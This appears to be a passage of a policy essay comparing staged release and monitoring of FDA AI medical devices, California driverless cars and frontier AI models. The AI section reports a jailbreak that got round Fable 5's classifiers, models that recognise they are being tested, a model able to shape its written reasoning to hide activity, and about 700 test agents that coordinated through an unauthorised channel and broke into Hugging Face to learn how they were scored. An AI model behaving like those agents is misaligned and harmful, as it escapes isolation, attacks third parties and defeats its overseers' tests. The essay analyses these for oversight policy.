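*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled, after a median of 1.2 years. Only 13 of the 43 had reported clinical studies, compared with about half of AI devices overall. Devices without such studies may fail more often, but they may also differ in type, age or how widely hospitals use them. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* argues that if less rigorous approval does lead to more problems, hospitals should hold off on using new devices widely, and the devices should enter the market in a controlled way, with closer monitoring, until good evidence is available.

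A device is recalled only after somebody notices a fault, so a recall rate of 5 or 6 per cent does not show that the other devices work well. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's adverse event database cannot capture a gradual loss of accuracy, which is not a reportable event. If the wrist software's detection rate fell from 90 to 85 per cent, it would miss one more fracture in every 20, and each miss would look like an ordinary mistake. MHRA describes a similar weakness in British surveillance rules, which assume that changes in performance are distinct and detectable.

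Figures on drift itself are harder to interpret because measured performance also varies by chance. Octopath presented a model whose sensitivity, about 91 per cent, varied notably from week to week, and attributed the variation to changes in the patients. With 50 positive cases a week and no drift, the measured sensitivity would usually range from about 83 to 99 per cent.

### Who can do the monitoring

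The FDA expects manufacturers to monitor their devices, but hospitals hold the records needed to check whether the software was right. A hospital may not have the staff to compile them, and it may see too few cases to learn much. Suppose one hospital treats 20 wrist fractures a month and investigates whenever the software misses six or more. If the software still detected 90 per cent of fractures, this rule would cause a false alarm in about 1 per cent of months. If detection fell to 80 per cent, the rule would have only a 20 per cent chance of catching the fall in any month, compared with 97 per cent for the pooled check of 200 fractures.

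Somebody also has to establish the correct diagnosis independently of the software. If radiologists rely on the software, they may miss the same fractures it does, and the monitoring will show no problem. A hospital would need experts to read a sample of X-rays without seeing the software's results, which takes still more staff time.

*Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman, 2025) suggests concentrating surveillance on devices that are both unpredictable and able to cause meaningful harm, and relying on general safety procedures for the rest. This would save effort, but regulators would have to define "unpredictable" carefully, because a locked model that always gives the same answer to the same X-ray can still become less accurate when a hospital changes its equipment.

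Pooling records would help where numbers are small. The Airlock explored using the NHS's Federated Data Platform, a shared data system, to monitor Safe Summarisation. PANProfiler's developers proposed a national reference set of tissue slides so that independent assessors could test different products and versions on the same slides. But a fixed set cannot reveal drift caused by a hospital's own patients or equipment, and the MHRA accepts that a reference set may not replace local checks.

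The FDA has not settled what monitoring it will expect for AI devices in general. Its 2025 draft guidance on managing these devices throughout their use discusses plans to detect drift, according to *From Bench to Bedside*. A later FDA agenda still listed that guidance among documents to finish, but not in the top-priority group. In August 2026, the FDA asked for views on monitoring devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). Many of these devices rely on another company's general-purpose model, and an update to that model can change how the device behaves even if the device's manufacturer has changed nothing.

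## Driverless cars in California: separate permits for each step

California stages the release of driverless cars more explicitly than regulators stage the release of medical software. A company must first test its cars with a human ready to take over, then test them without one, before opening them to the public, and each step needs its own permit. Regulators have also withdrawn permission, suspending one company's driverless permits in 2023 and banning another's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026.

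### Two agencies and three steps

The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car may use public roads. To carry passengers, a company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses private passenger carriers.

| Step | DMV permit | Passenger service the commission can allow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Testing with a safety driver | Free rides with a driver in the car |
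| 2 | Testing without a driver | Free rides without a driver |
| 3 | Deployment | Paid rides |

The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains how the two agencies divide the work. The DMV must be satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk of death or injury. The commission's staff then review a passenger safety plan, which covers matters such as hostile strangers and how riders can get help. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a draft ruling by one of the commissioners, notes that the commission's permission lapses automatically if the DMV suspends a permit.

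Cities have no veto at either agency. In early 2026 San Diego's transit agency objected to an expansion by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, because it feared that stalled cars would block trolley tracks. The commission's staff replied that road safety was the DMV's responsibility and that the commission had already rejected local control. They approved the expansion in August. Three months later, after an incident at a San Diego trolley station, local transport officials again asked for more control (Murga, 2026, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*).

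### Areas, roads, speeds and hours

Each driverless permit specifies an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the company has designed the car to drive. Each condition can be set or changed separately. In 2022, when Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, first won permission to charge for driverless rides, it could do so only on certain San Francisco streets, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour and not in heavy rain or fog.

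Waymo's permit has grown mainly by area:

| DMV approval | Commission approval | What the agencies added |
|---|---|---|
| By December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | San Francisco and part of San Mateo County |
| 11 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | Parts of the Los Angeles area and more of the San Francisco Peninsula |
| 17 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | San José and its surroundings |
| 21 November 2025 | 14 August 2026 | Further parts of northern and southern California, and a new vehicle, the Ojai |

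The other modules had almost no limits left by 2026. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) covers every type of road, every speed limit, all hours and all weather except widespread snow or ice. Within those limits, Waymo decides where and when to drive. It did not open freeway rides to the public until November 2025, although its permit had included freeways since at least that March. Much of the actual staging was therefore voluntary, and Waymo could have expanded faster without further approval.

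Companies new to the commission's programmes must attest that their cars have driven in California for 30 days before carrying passengers. Los Angeles's transport department asked for a fresh attestation whenever a company added a new type of road, such as freeways. Baker's draft, published in September 2026, rejected the request because an established company already has experience on the road. Waymo lost its permission to drive on freeways two months later.

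### The rules adopted in April 2026

The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced a general revision of the rules, with some changes taking effect immediately and others over the following months. A company must now complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply for deployment. Vehicles over 10,000 pounds, previously excluded, may now follow the same steps but must complete 500,000 miles in each testing stage. Driverless trucks must also stay off local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, unless the roads are on a direct route between places such as depots and fuel stations.

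The DMV can now restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speed or weather conditions without suspending the whole permit. Local emergency officials can order driverless cars out of an area, and companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes. Since 1 July, police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to Inside Global Tech. The notice carries no fine. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies driverless cars, told ABC7 News (*Driverless cars can now get citations*) that even a fine of several hundred dollars would mean little to a large company, and that what happens next is what matters. The notices could matter more than fines if the DMV uses them to decide on restrictions.

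The revision also changed the data that companies report. Previously they had to count disengagements, meaning times when a car left autonomous mode, including when a safety driver took over as a precaution. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that these counts gave no meaningful information about safety. They also made a company with cautious safety drivers look worse than one with careless drivers. Companies now report failures that stop the system from driving reliably, as well as hard braking, immobilised cars, collisions and miles driven. The mileage lets the DMV calculate rates, so it can tell whether a rise in failures reflects worse driving or just more miles.

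### Simulation, test tracks and safety cases

Before a car drives alone, engineers test it in simulation and on closed tracks. In simulation, they often start with a real encounter, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, and create hundreds of versions by varying the speeds, distances and visibility. They can then multiply the collision rate in each situation by how often that situation occurs. Suppose a pedestrian steps out like this once every 100,000 miles, and the simulated car hits one in 1,000 of them. The model then predicts one such collision every 100 million miles, which is too rare for road tests to measure.

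Simulation can also replay real crashes. In 2021 John Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo reconstructed 72 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the vehicles with a simulated Waymo. The Waymo avoided all 52 collisions when it replaced the vehicle that started the crash, and 82 per cent of 39 collisions when it replaced the other vehicle.

These results support the claim that the cars avoid common human errors, but they can't reveal errors that only a driverless car would make. Eliminating speeding and drunk driving would have prevented most past crashes, but a driverless car may still misread a row of traffic cones that any human driver would understand. If engineers leave a situation out of the simulation, it adds nothing to the predicted crash rate, however dangerous it is. Closed tracks test real sensors and brakes against staged hazards, but they too can only include hazards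 that someone has thought of.

The company presents its evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. For example, a claim that the car will stop for school buses might rest on simulations, track tests and observations from supervised driving. California requires a comprehensive description of the argument and of how the evidence supports it, but not all the evidence, so an official can spot a missing argument more easily than a faulty simulation. The DMV decided against requiring all the evidence because it can be highly technical and voluminous, and because no single standard covers automated driving.

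### How many miles would prove a car safe

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how much driving it would take to establish safety without such models. At the time, Americans suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, showing with 95 per cent confidence that a driverless car is no worse takes about

3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

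without a death. The requirements grow quickly for more precise claims:

| What the company wants to show | Miles needed | Time for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Injury rate no worse than human drivers', if nobody is injured | 3.9 million | 2 months |
| Death rate no worse than human drivers', if nobody dies | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Death rate, to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
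| Death rate 20 per cent lower than human drivers' | 11 billion | 500 years |

A single death would raise the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million. The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same, but companies update their software many times over such distances. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers need other ways to demonstrate safety and that regulation has to adapt as evidence arrives. Their figures support staged authorisation, because only a large fleet on public roads can accumulate this many miles.

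They also show that California's minimum mileage establishes little. Human drivers would cause about 0.04 reported injuries in 50,000 miles, and even a car ten times as dangerous would have about a two in three chance of finishing the test without injuring anyone. The requirement can expose frequent faults, such as cars that freeze at junctions, but it has almost no power to detect a rare and serious one.

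### Cruise

On 10 August 2023 the commission voted three to one to authorise Waymo and Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, although the city's fire chief had reported 55 cases that year of driverless cars getting in firefighters' way. The decision widened the permitted area and hours of Cruise's paid service at the same time, with no limit on the number of cars. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet while the agency investigated.

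On the night of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman in central San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, ran her over and stopped. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, the company showed them video that ended when the car first stopped, and did not mention that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, citing both the safety of the cars and misrepresentation by the company. Cruise could still test with safety drivers.

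Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, gave a somewhat different account. It found that staff had tried to play the whole video in several meetings with officials, but a poor internet connection had interfered. Even so, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the DMV meeting, and nobody at the meeting told the officials. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators.

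The car's cameras recorded the fault clearly, but the DMV depended on the company to report what they had recorded, and that reporting failed. Oversight of advanced AI models also depends on companies' own reports. The DMV found out only because a second agency had the information. Cruise's cars continued to carry passengers with the same software during the three weeks between the collision and the suspension. Once the DMV knew, its permit system let it take the cars off the road immediately.

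The stages before release were unlikely to reveal the fault. When Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars that November, it estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a 50,000-mile test would have had at most a 0.5 per cent chance of producing one. Engineers could have found the fault in simulation only if they had thought to simulate a person trapped under the car.

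Cruise's chief executive resigned in November 2023. The company later paid 112,500 dollars to settle with the commission, 1.5 million dollars to the federal road safety agency, and 500,000 dollars in a criminal case over a false report to that agency. These sums were tiny compared with the more than 10 billion dollars that General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing the permits and the public's trust did far more damage, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

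The 2026 rules expand collision reporting, but the cars' official crash recorder would not have settled this dispute, because the dragging happened after the collision. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines the recorder as a device that records information about the sensors for the 30 seconds before a collision.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has published much more evidence than Cruise did. In 2025 a team at the company led by Kristofer Kusano compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel in four metropolitan areas with estimates for human drivers in the same places:

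| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at junctions, with any injury | 96 per cent | 87 to 99 |
| Vehicles colliding at junctions, with an airbag deployed | 91 per cent | 76 to 98 |
| All crashes with a serious injury or death | 85 per cent | 39 to 99 |

Crashes that injured pedestrians were 92 per cent less common, and those that injured cyclists were 82 per cent less common. The company has since driven much further. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that in November 2026 the company was claiming 95 per cent fewer serious crashes and 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries.

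Waymo employees wrote the 2025 comparison and chose its methods, although a journal reviewed it and other researchers can check the crash reports. Waymo staff also co-wrote a study with the insurer Swiss Re, which has its own reasons to measure claims accurately. That study found a similar pattern in liability claims, with two injury claims over 25.3 million miles, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers.

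Critics also question the comparison with an average driver. That average includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking, so a sober driver in a new car would be a harder standard to beat. This matters more if robotaxis mostly replace careful taxi drivers than if they replace people driving home from bars. Adjusting for minor crashes that people never report to the police also adds uncertainty. But only a very large error could cancel a reduction of 80 or 90 per cent, so the evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets is strong.

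The evidence about deaths is much weaker, as Koopman has long argued. By September 2025 Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles without a driver. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human driving over that distance would result in about 1.4 deaths on average, with a one in four chance of none. It is also unclear which deaths to count. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stationary vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. That death would be included in a count of all deaths in crashes involving a Waymo, but not in a count of those a Waymo caused.

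### Federal recalls and investigations

Average crash rates can also hide specific faults, which federal regulators have repeatedly investigated. Recalling a driverless car usually means updating its software. In May 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 cars over collisions with gates and chains. That December it recalled more than 3,000 because some had driven past school buses that had stopped for children. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported further cases after an earlier software update that was meant to fix the problem.

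In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and the federal road safety agency opened an investigation. Waymo said the car braked from 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. The model may be right about braking, but investigators also have to consider whether a careful driver would have been going 17 miles per hour past a school at drop-off time.

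### The freeway ban

The clearest case in which monitoring changed Waymo's permit began on 18 May 2026, when its cars drove into active construction zones on freeways. Waymo paused freeway rides, and in June it filed a recall that described more than a dozen such incidents. It resumed the rides later in the year. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

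The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. A spokesperson quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* said that "recurring incursions" into zones with workers and equipment posed an imminent hazard, despite earlier restrictions and corrective action. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the ban covers both the deployment permit and the driverless testing permit. Waymo still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so freeway driving has returned to the first step of the permit process while driving on city streets remains at the third.

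Waymo called the episodes largely isolated and pointed out that nobody was hurt on Highway 101. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the company also restricted its freeway service in other states, where the DMV has no authority. The absence of injuries counts in the DMV's favour, because the agency acted on near misses instead of waiting for a car to hit a construction worker. Waymo's crash statistics could not have prompted the ban, because they exclude cases where a car drives into a closed lane without hitting anything. The 2025 comparison also left out freeways, so it was weak evidence for allowing driverless cars on them.

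The response was quick, but it relied on judgement rather than a trigger set in advance. After May, nobody had announced how many further incidents would end the freeway service. The conditions for lifting the ban are also open-ended. The DMV wants Waymo to show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, but has given no timetable.

The DMV could set a numerical standard, which should count construction zones instead of miles, since most freeway miles have none. If it wanted 95 per cent confidence that a car enters fewer than one closed zone in 1,000, Waymo's cars would have to pass about 3,000 closed zones without entering one. Waymo could do this with safety drivers in the cars, provided they recorded every time they had to intervene.

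## Advanced AI models: access widened group by group

Developers of advanced AI models have mostly decided the stages of release themselves, usually opening a model to one group of users after another, whereas a driverless car company in California needs a permit before each new stage. In 2026 the US government began to influence developers' decisions, and it kept one of the leading models from the public for almost three weeks.

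An early example is GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce spam and false news, so it first published only the smallest of four versions. It published larger ones in May and August and the largest in November, by which time it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Because anyone could download and keep each version, OpenAI could withhold later versions but could not recall those it had already published. The delay also protected people less than it seemed to, because two outside researchers published a comparable model that August.

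### Claude Mythos and Fable

The releases of 2026 involved far more capable models and followed one another quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on advanced AI |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to approved users |
| 12 June | The US government imposes export controls, and Anthropic withdraws both |
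| 26 June | Some US organisations may use Mythos 5 again. OpenAI offers GPT-5.6 to selected partners |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public |
| 9 July | Planned date for the general release of GPT-5.6 |

Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model unusually good at finding software flaws, which helps both people who repair programs and people who break into them. Anthropic reasoned that the software industry needed time to prepare, according to Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, according to its *Project Glasswing*. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that the company later invited about 150 more.

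Besides gathering evidence, this first stage could make the second one safer. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) explains that the early users' software serves hundreds of millions of people, so repairing a flaw there protects many who never use the model. By contrast, sowing coated beans on 20 farms does not make earthworms hardier on the next 400.

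On 9 June, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. The public version, Fable 5, came with classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. If a classifier flagged a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older, weaker model answered instead. Mythos 5, with the hacking restrictions lifted, went to the existing partners. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists that would lift the biology restrictions but keep those on hacking. Each module of this release paired a dangerous ability with a group of users who had a good reason to need it.

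Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months before the release (nine weeks, in fact), the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a public release. Anthropic justified the change by citing its new safeguards and did not claim that the preview had shown the model to be harmless. The decision to expand access therefore depended mainly on further tests before release, and less on monitoring of the first stage.

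### Three days on the market

The government's letter reached Anthropic on the afternoon of 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off access for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter did not explain the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence.

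The concern came from a report by researchers at Amazon. They had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards, and used it to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this revealed no special danger, because several weaker models found the same flaws and every model Anthropic tested could write the same code.

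A senior administration official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* instead blamed the company's response to the problem. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

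Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic says that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the withdrawal was probably a false alarm, though the government has not published the evidence that would settle this.

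As a recall, the episode was effective. Anthropic removed a product used around the world within hours of receiving the letter, while the FDA took four years to remove Makena after its trial failed. But the government had not said beforehand what result would lead to a recall. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticises the decision as arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but wants Congress to set out a fair and open procedure.

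Anthropic and several partners have since begun work on a scale that could support a trigger. It scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes the user beyond what other tools already allow;
- how many different kinds of attack it makes possible;
- how little work it takes to turn it into a real attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. Anthropic proposes to start countermeasures immediately for the most severe class, but has not named a score that would require it to withdraw a model. The scale would also be more convincing if someone other than the developer did the scoring.

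### GPT-5.6 and the choice of first users

Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked the company to restrict it to approved partners at first. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) describes this as the first such request to an American AI company before a release. About 20 organisations took part, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that the White House cleared the wider release in July, after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives.

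OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company used the preview to learn whether the safeguards constrained misuse and whether they got in the way of ordinary work. A small group of trusted partners can test the effect on ordinary work quite well, since they will complain when the model refuses a reasonable request. The group is poorly suited to testing the effect on misuse, because organisations that the government has approved are the least likely to attack anyone. Two weeks without misuse among them is almost no evidence of what criminals will do. Only testers who deliberately act as attackers can provide that evidence before the public release.

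### The executive order and licensing in practice

The order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for early government access. The director of the National Security Agency would designate any model above the test's threshold a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. Developers and officials would choose those partners together. In the same section, the president ruled out using the order to create a mandatory licence.

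The administration completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. According to Fortune (2026), the public and much of the industry still did not know which models it covered, what the thresholds were or who counted as a trusted partner.

Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article on the legal website Lawfare. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, makes the fuller argument. The government now sets the standard a model must meet, influences who gets it early, and tells companies when they can release it. No single step amounts to licensing, but a company that saw Anthropic lose access to its customers will hesitate to refuse a request. OpenAI agreed to its limited preview two weeks after that withdrawal.

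There is also a case for the official description of the order as voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* places the order in a longer American tradition of voluntary testing. OpenAI itself called its arrangement voluntary (Fortune, 2026). Lawyers writing for Just Security argue that the administration could not lawfully have required permits without a statute, and that courts would have stopped it.

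The licensing argument fits the events of June and July better. The government removed one product, and OpenAI waited for clearance before widening access to the other. But a real licence would have given the companies a known standard and some protection once they had met it. US officials helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, yet the Commerce Department stopped it three days after the launch. Under these arrangements, neither a company nor an outsider can tell which result will allow the next stage of access.

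### What stands in for the pre-release model

Developers cannot simulate how millions of people will use an AI system, so they predict its effects from several kinds of test. Capability tests measure what a system can do. OpenAI, for example, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that series, on the code of the Chromium and Firefox web browsers. The model found flaws and some building blocks for an attack, but did not assemble a complete attack on its own. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "critical" level in its safety policy. The company acknowledged that such tests cannot capture every way people might combine a model with other tools.

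A capability test can also change the terms of a release. Anthropic asked its models to predict how genetic changes would affect the shell of a harmless virus used in gene therapy. Anthropic's models outperformed specialised biological models, although nobody had trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic was no longer sure that blocking a short list of weapons questions was enough, so it sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model.

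Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to reach the dangerous abilities. Before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic offered rewards for a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a whole class of harmful behaviour, and nobody found one in more than 1,000 hours. Attackers could still find one after release, because together they can spend far more time looking. If finding one takes 3,300 hours of work on average, a 1,000-hour test would miss it about three times in four, but 1,000 attackers spending ten hours each would have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Skill also matters. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first attempt. OpenAI tries to narrow the gap between testers' and attackers' effort with automated attacks, which used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing on a single high-end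 chip.

The third kind of prediction is a risk estimate, in which the developer uses the test results to judge how likely serious harm is. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reviewed one of Anthropic's estimates in October 2026. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against its intentions was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and doubted that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed.

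METR's estimate will soon become less reliable because it is based on the limited ability of current models, and developers now replace their models every few months with more capable ones. A prediction based on good safeguards could hold for the next model if the safeguards still worked.

### Detecting misuse after release

Monitoring begins while the model is answering. In GPT-5.6, a classifier can pause a reply while a larger model examines the conversation, and OpenAI may then review the user's other conversations for a pattern. Anthropic keeps all traffic from its most capable models, including business customers' traffic, for 30 days so its staff can study attacks spread over many requests.

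These wider reviews are necessary because misuse is rare. Suppose one session in 10,000 is malicious, and a classifier flags 99 per cent of malicious sessions and 5 per cent of the rest. In a million sessions, it would flag 99 malicious ones and about 50,000 harmless ones. It might be tolerable to block all the flagged sessions, since the harmless users would still get an answer from a weaker model, but not to close all the accounts behind them.

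Developers also rely on outside reports. After the June withdrawal, Anthropic opened a reward programme for people who find ways round Fable 5's safeguards and began setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. But a developer normally sees only the conversation, not what the user does afterwards. If an attacker uses the model to write part of a program and breaks into a hospital's computers with it six weeks later, the developer may have deleted the conversation records before anybody connects them to the attack. Vaccine monitoring can link each dose to a later diagnosis, but nobody has built an equivalent system for AI.

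Outside reviewers can check whether a company's monitoring is as good as the company claims if they see enough of the evidence. METR saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its risk report, and thought after seeing them that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The company policies that should connect monitoring to later predictions are also weak. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Few companies had a systematic way of looking for risks they had not already listed, a weakness shared by Europe's monitoring of modified maize. Most therefore had little to add to their risk models except new measurements of known risks.

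### Models that suspect a test

Unlike a crop, an AI model that can recognise a test may behave well in it and worse in ordinary use. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that, in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test of its behaviour.

A model that considers whether it is being tested may behave just as well when the thought does not occur to it, but the tests cannot show this. Suppose a model completes 1,000 test runs without misbehaving. By the rule of three, its true rate of misbehaviour is probably below 0.3 per cent. If only 40 of those runs looked like ordinary use to the model, and only those are a fair guide to its ordinary behaviour, the upper limit rises to about 7 per cent. More tests of the same kind would help very little.

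Developers can make tests more realistic, for instance by basing them on records of real work. They can also read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, although this may become less dependable. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol could shape its written reasoning as instructed in 1.3 per cent of trials, which is still low but more than three times the 0.4 per cent for its predecessor. OpenAI treats this rate as a rough measure of a model's ability to hide what it is doing.

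Observation after release matters more for AI models than for most products because it provides the best evidence of how the models behave when they do not detect signs of a test. It should start with use by the developer's own staff, who are usually a new model's first users.

### Harm before any release

Staging by user group assumes that a model can do no harm until somebody outside the company gets it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves using tools such as web browsers and programs. During the testing, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have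 been to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test.

Rules about early users or public launches would not have prevented this, because the harm came from the test meant to supply the pre-release evidence. The escape of the rabbit virus from Wardang Island was similar. A staged scheme for AI would have to treat a model's first use inside the company as a separate stage, with conditions on internet access, the number of agents running at once and who monitors them.

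### Hosted models and published weights

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in an evening because the model ran on computers that it or its partners controlled. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with enough computing power can use to run the model. These developers can delete the original file but not the copies, so they lose control of the model, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

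Publishing weights also removes most of the safeguards described above. The classifiers, account reviews and 30-day records are part of the hosted service, and someone who runs the model at home can leave them out. Users can also retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Good safeguard test results for the hosted version therefore predict very little about the published one, and the developer has to assess what the model could do for someone who had removed every restriction.

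Publication has real advantages. Researchers can examine the model closely, small companies can adapt it cheaply, and no government or supplier can cut users off overnight, as happened to Fable 5's customers. These advantages justify looking for ways to approach publication gradually:

| Option | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Host the model first and publish the weights months later | What ordinary users do with it, and which jailbreaks appear | Shows little about use without safeguards |
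| Let testers retrain a hosted copy to remove its restrictions | What the model can do for a determined attacker | Covers only the methods the testers try |
| Give the weights to approved researchers | Faults that only close inspection can find | One leak is a full release |
| Publish smaller versions first, as with GPT-2 | How people misuse a weaker model | The largest may have abilities that the others lack |

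Leaks are a serious problem for the third option. If each of 50 research groups has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the weights, the chance that at least one group leaks them is about 40 per cent. Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody posted them online about a week later.

The last step, publishing the weights, cannot be undone whichever option the developer picks, so the early stages are useful only if the developer is still willing to stop. Keeping the weights private for now lets the developer decide later whether to release them. The American framework does little at this point. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that it explicitly avoids restricting open models after their release, so the only chance to act is before publication. A mandatory scheme would also face a constitutional question. Vagle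 (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licence for them.

### Proposals for approval like that of medicines

Several groups want to replace these improvised arrangements with something closer to the approval of medicines. Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop proposed this in *Safe before sale* (2023), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. They wanted developers to have to prove safety, and regulators to have access to a model throughout its life. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that independent auditors could verify limits on the development and release of advanced models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly calls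 for replacing trust in institutions with evidence that others can check.

The executive order excludes a scheme of this kind, but NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* observes that it also creates what one would need most, a government test of whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Put together with the releases of 2026, a full sequence might look like this:

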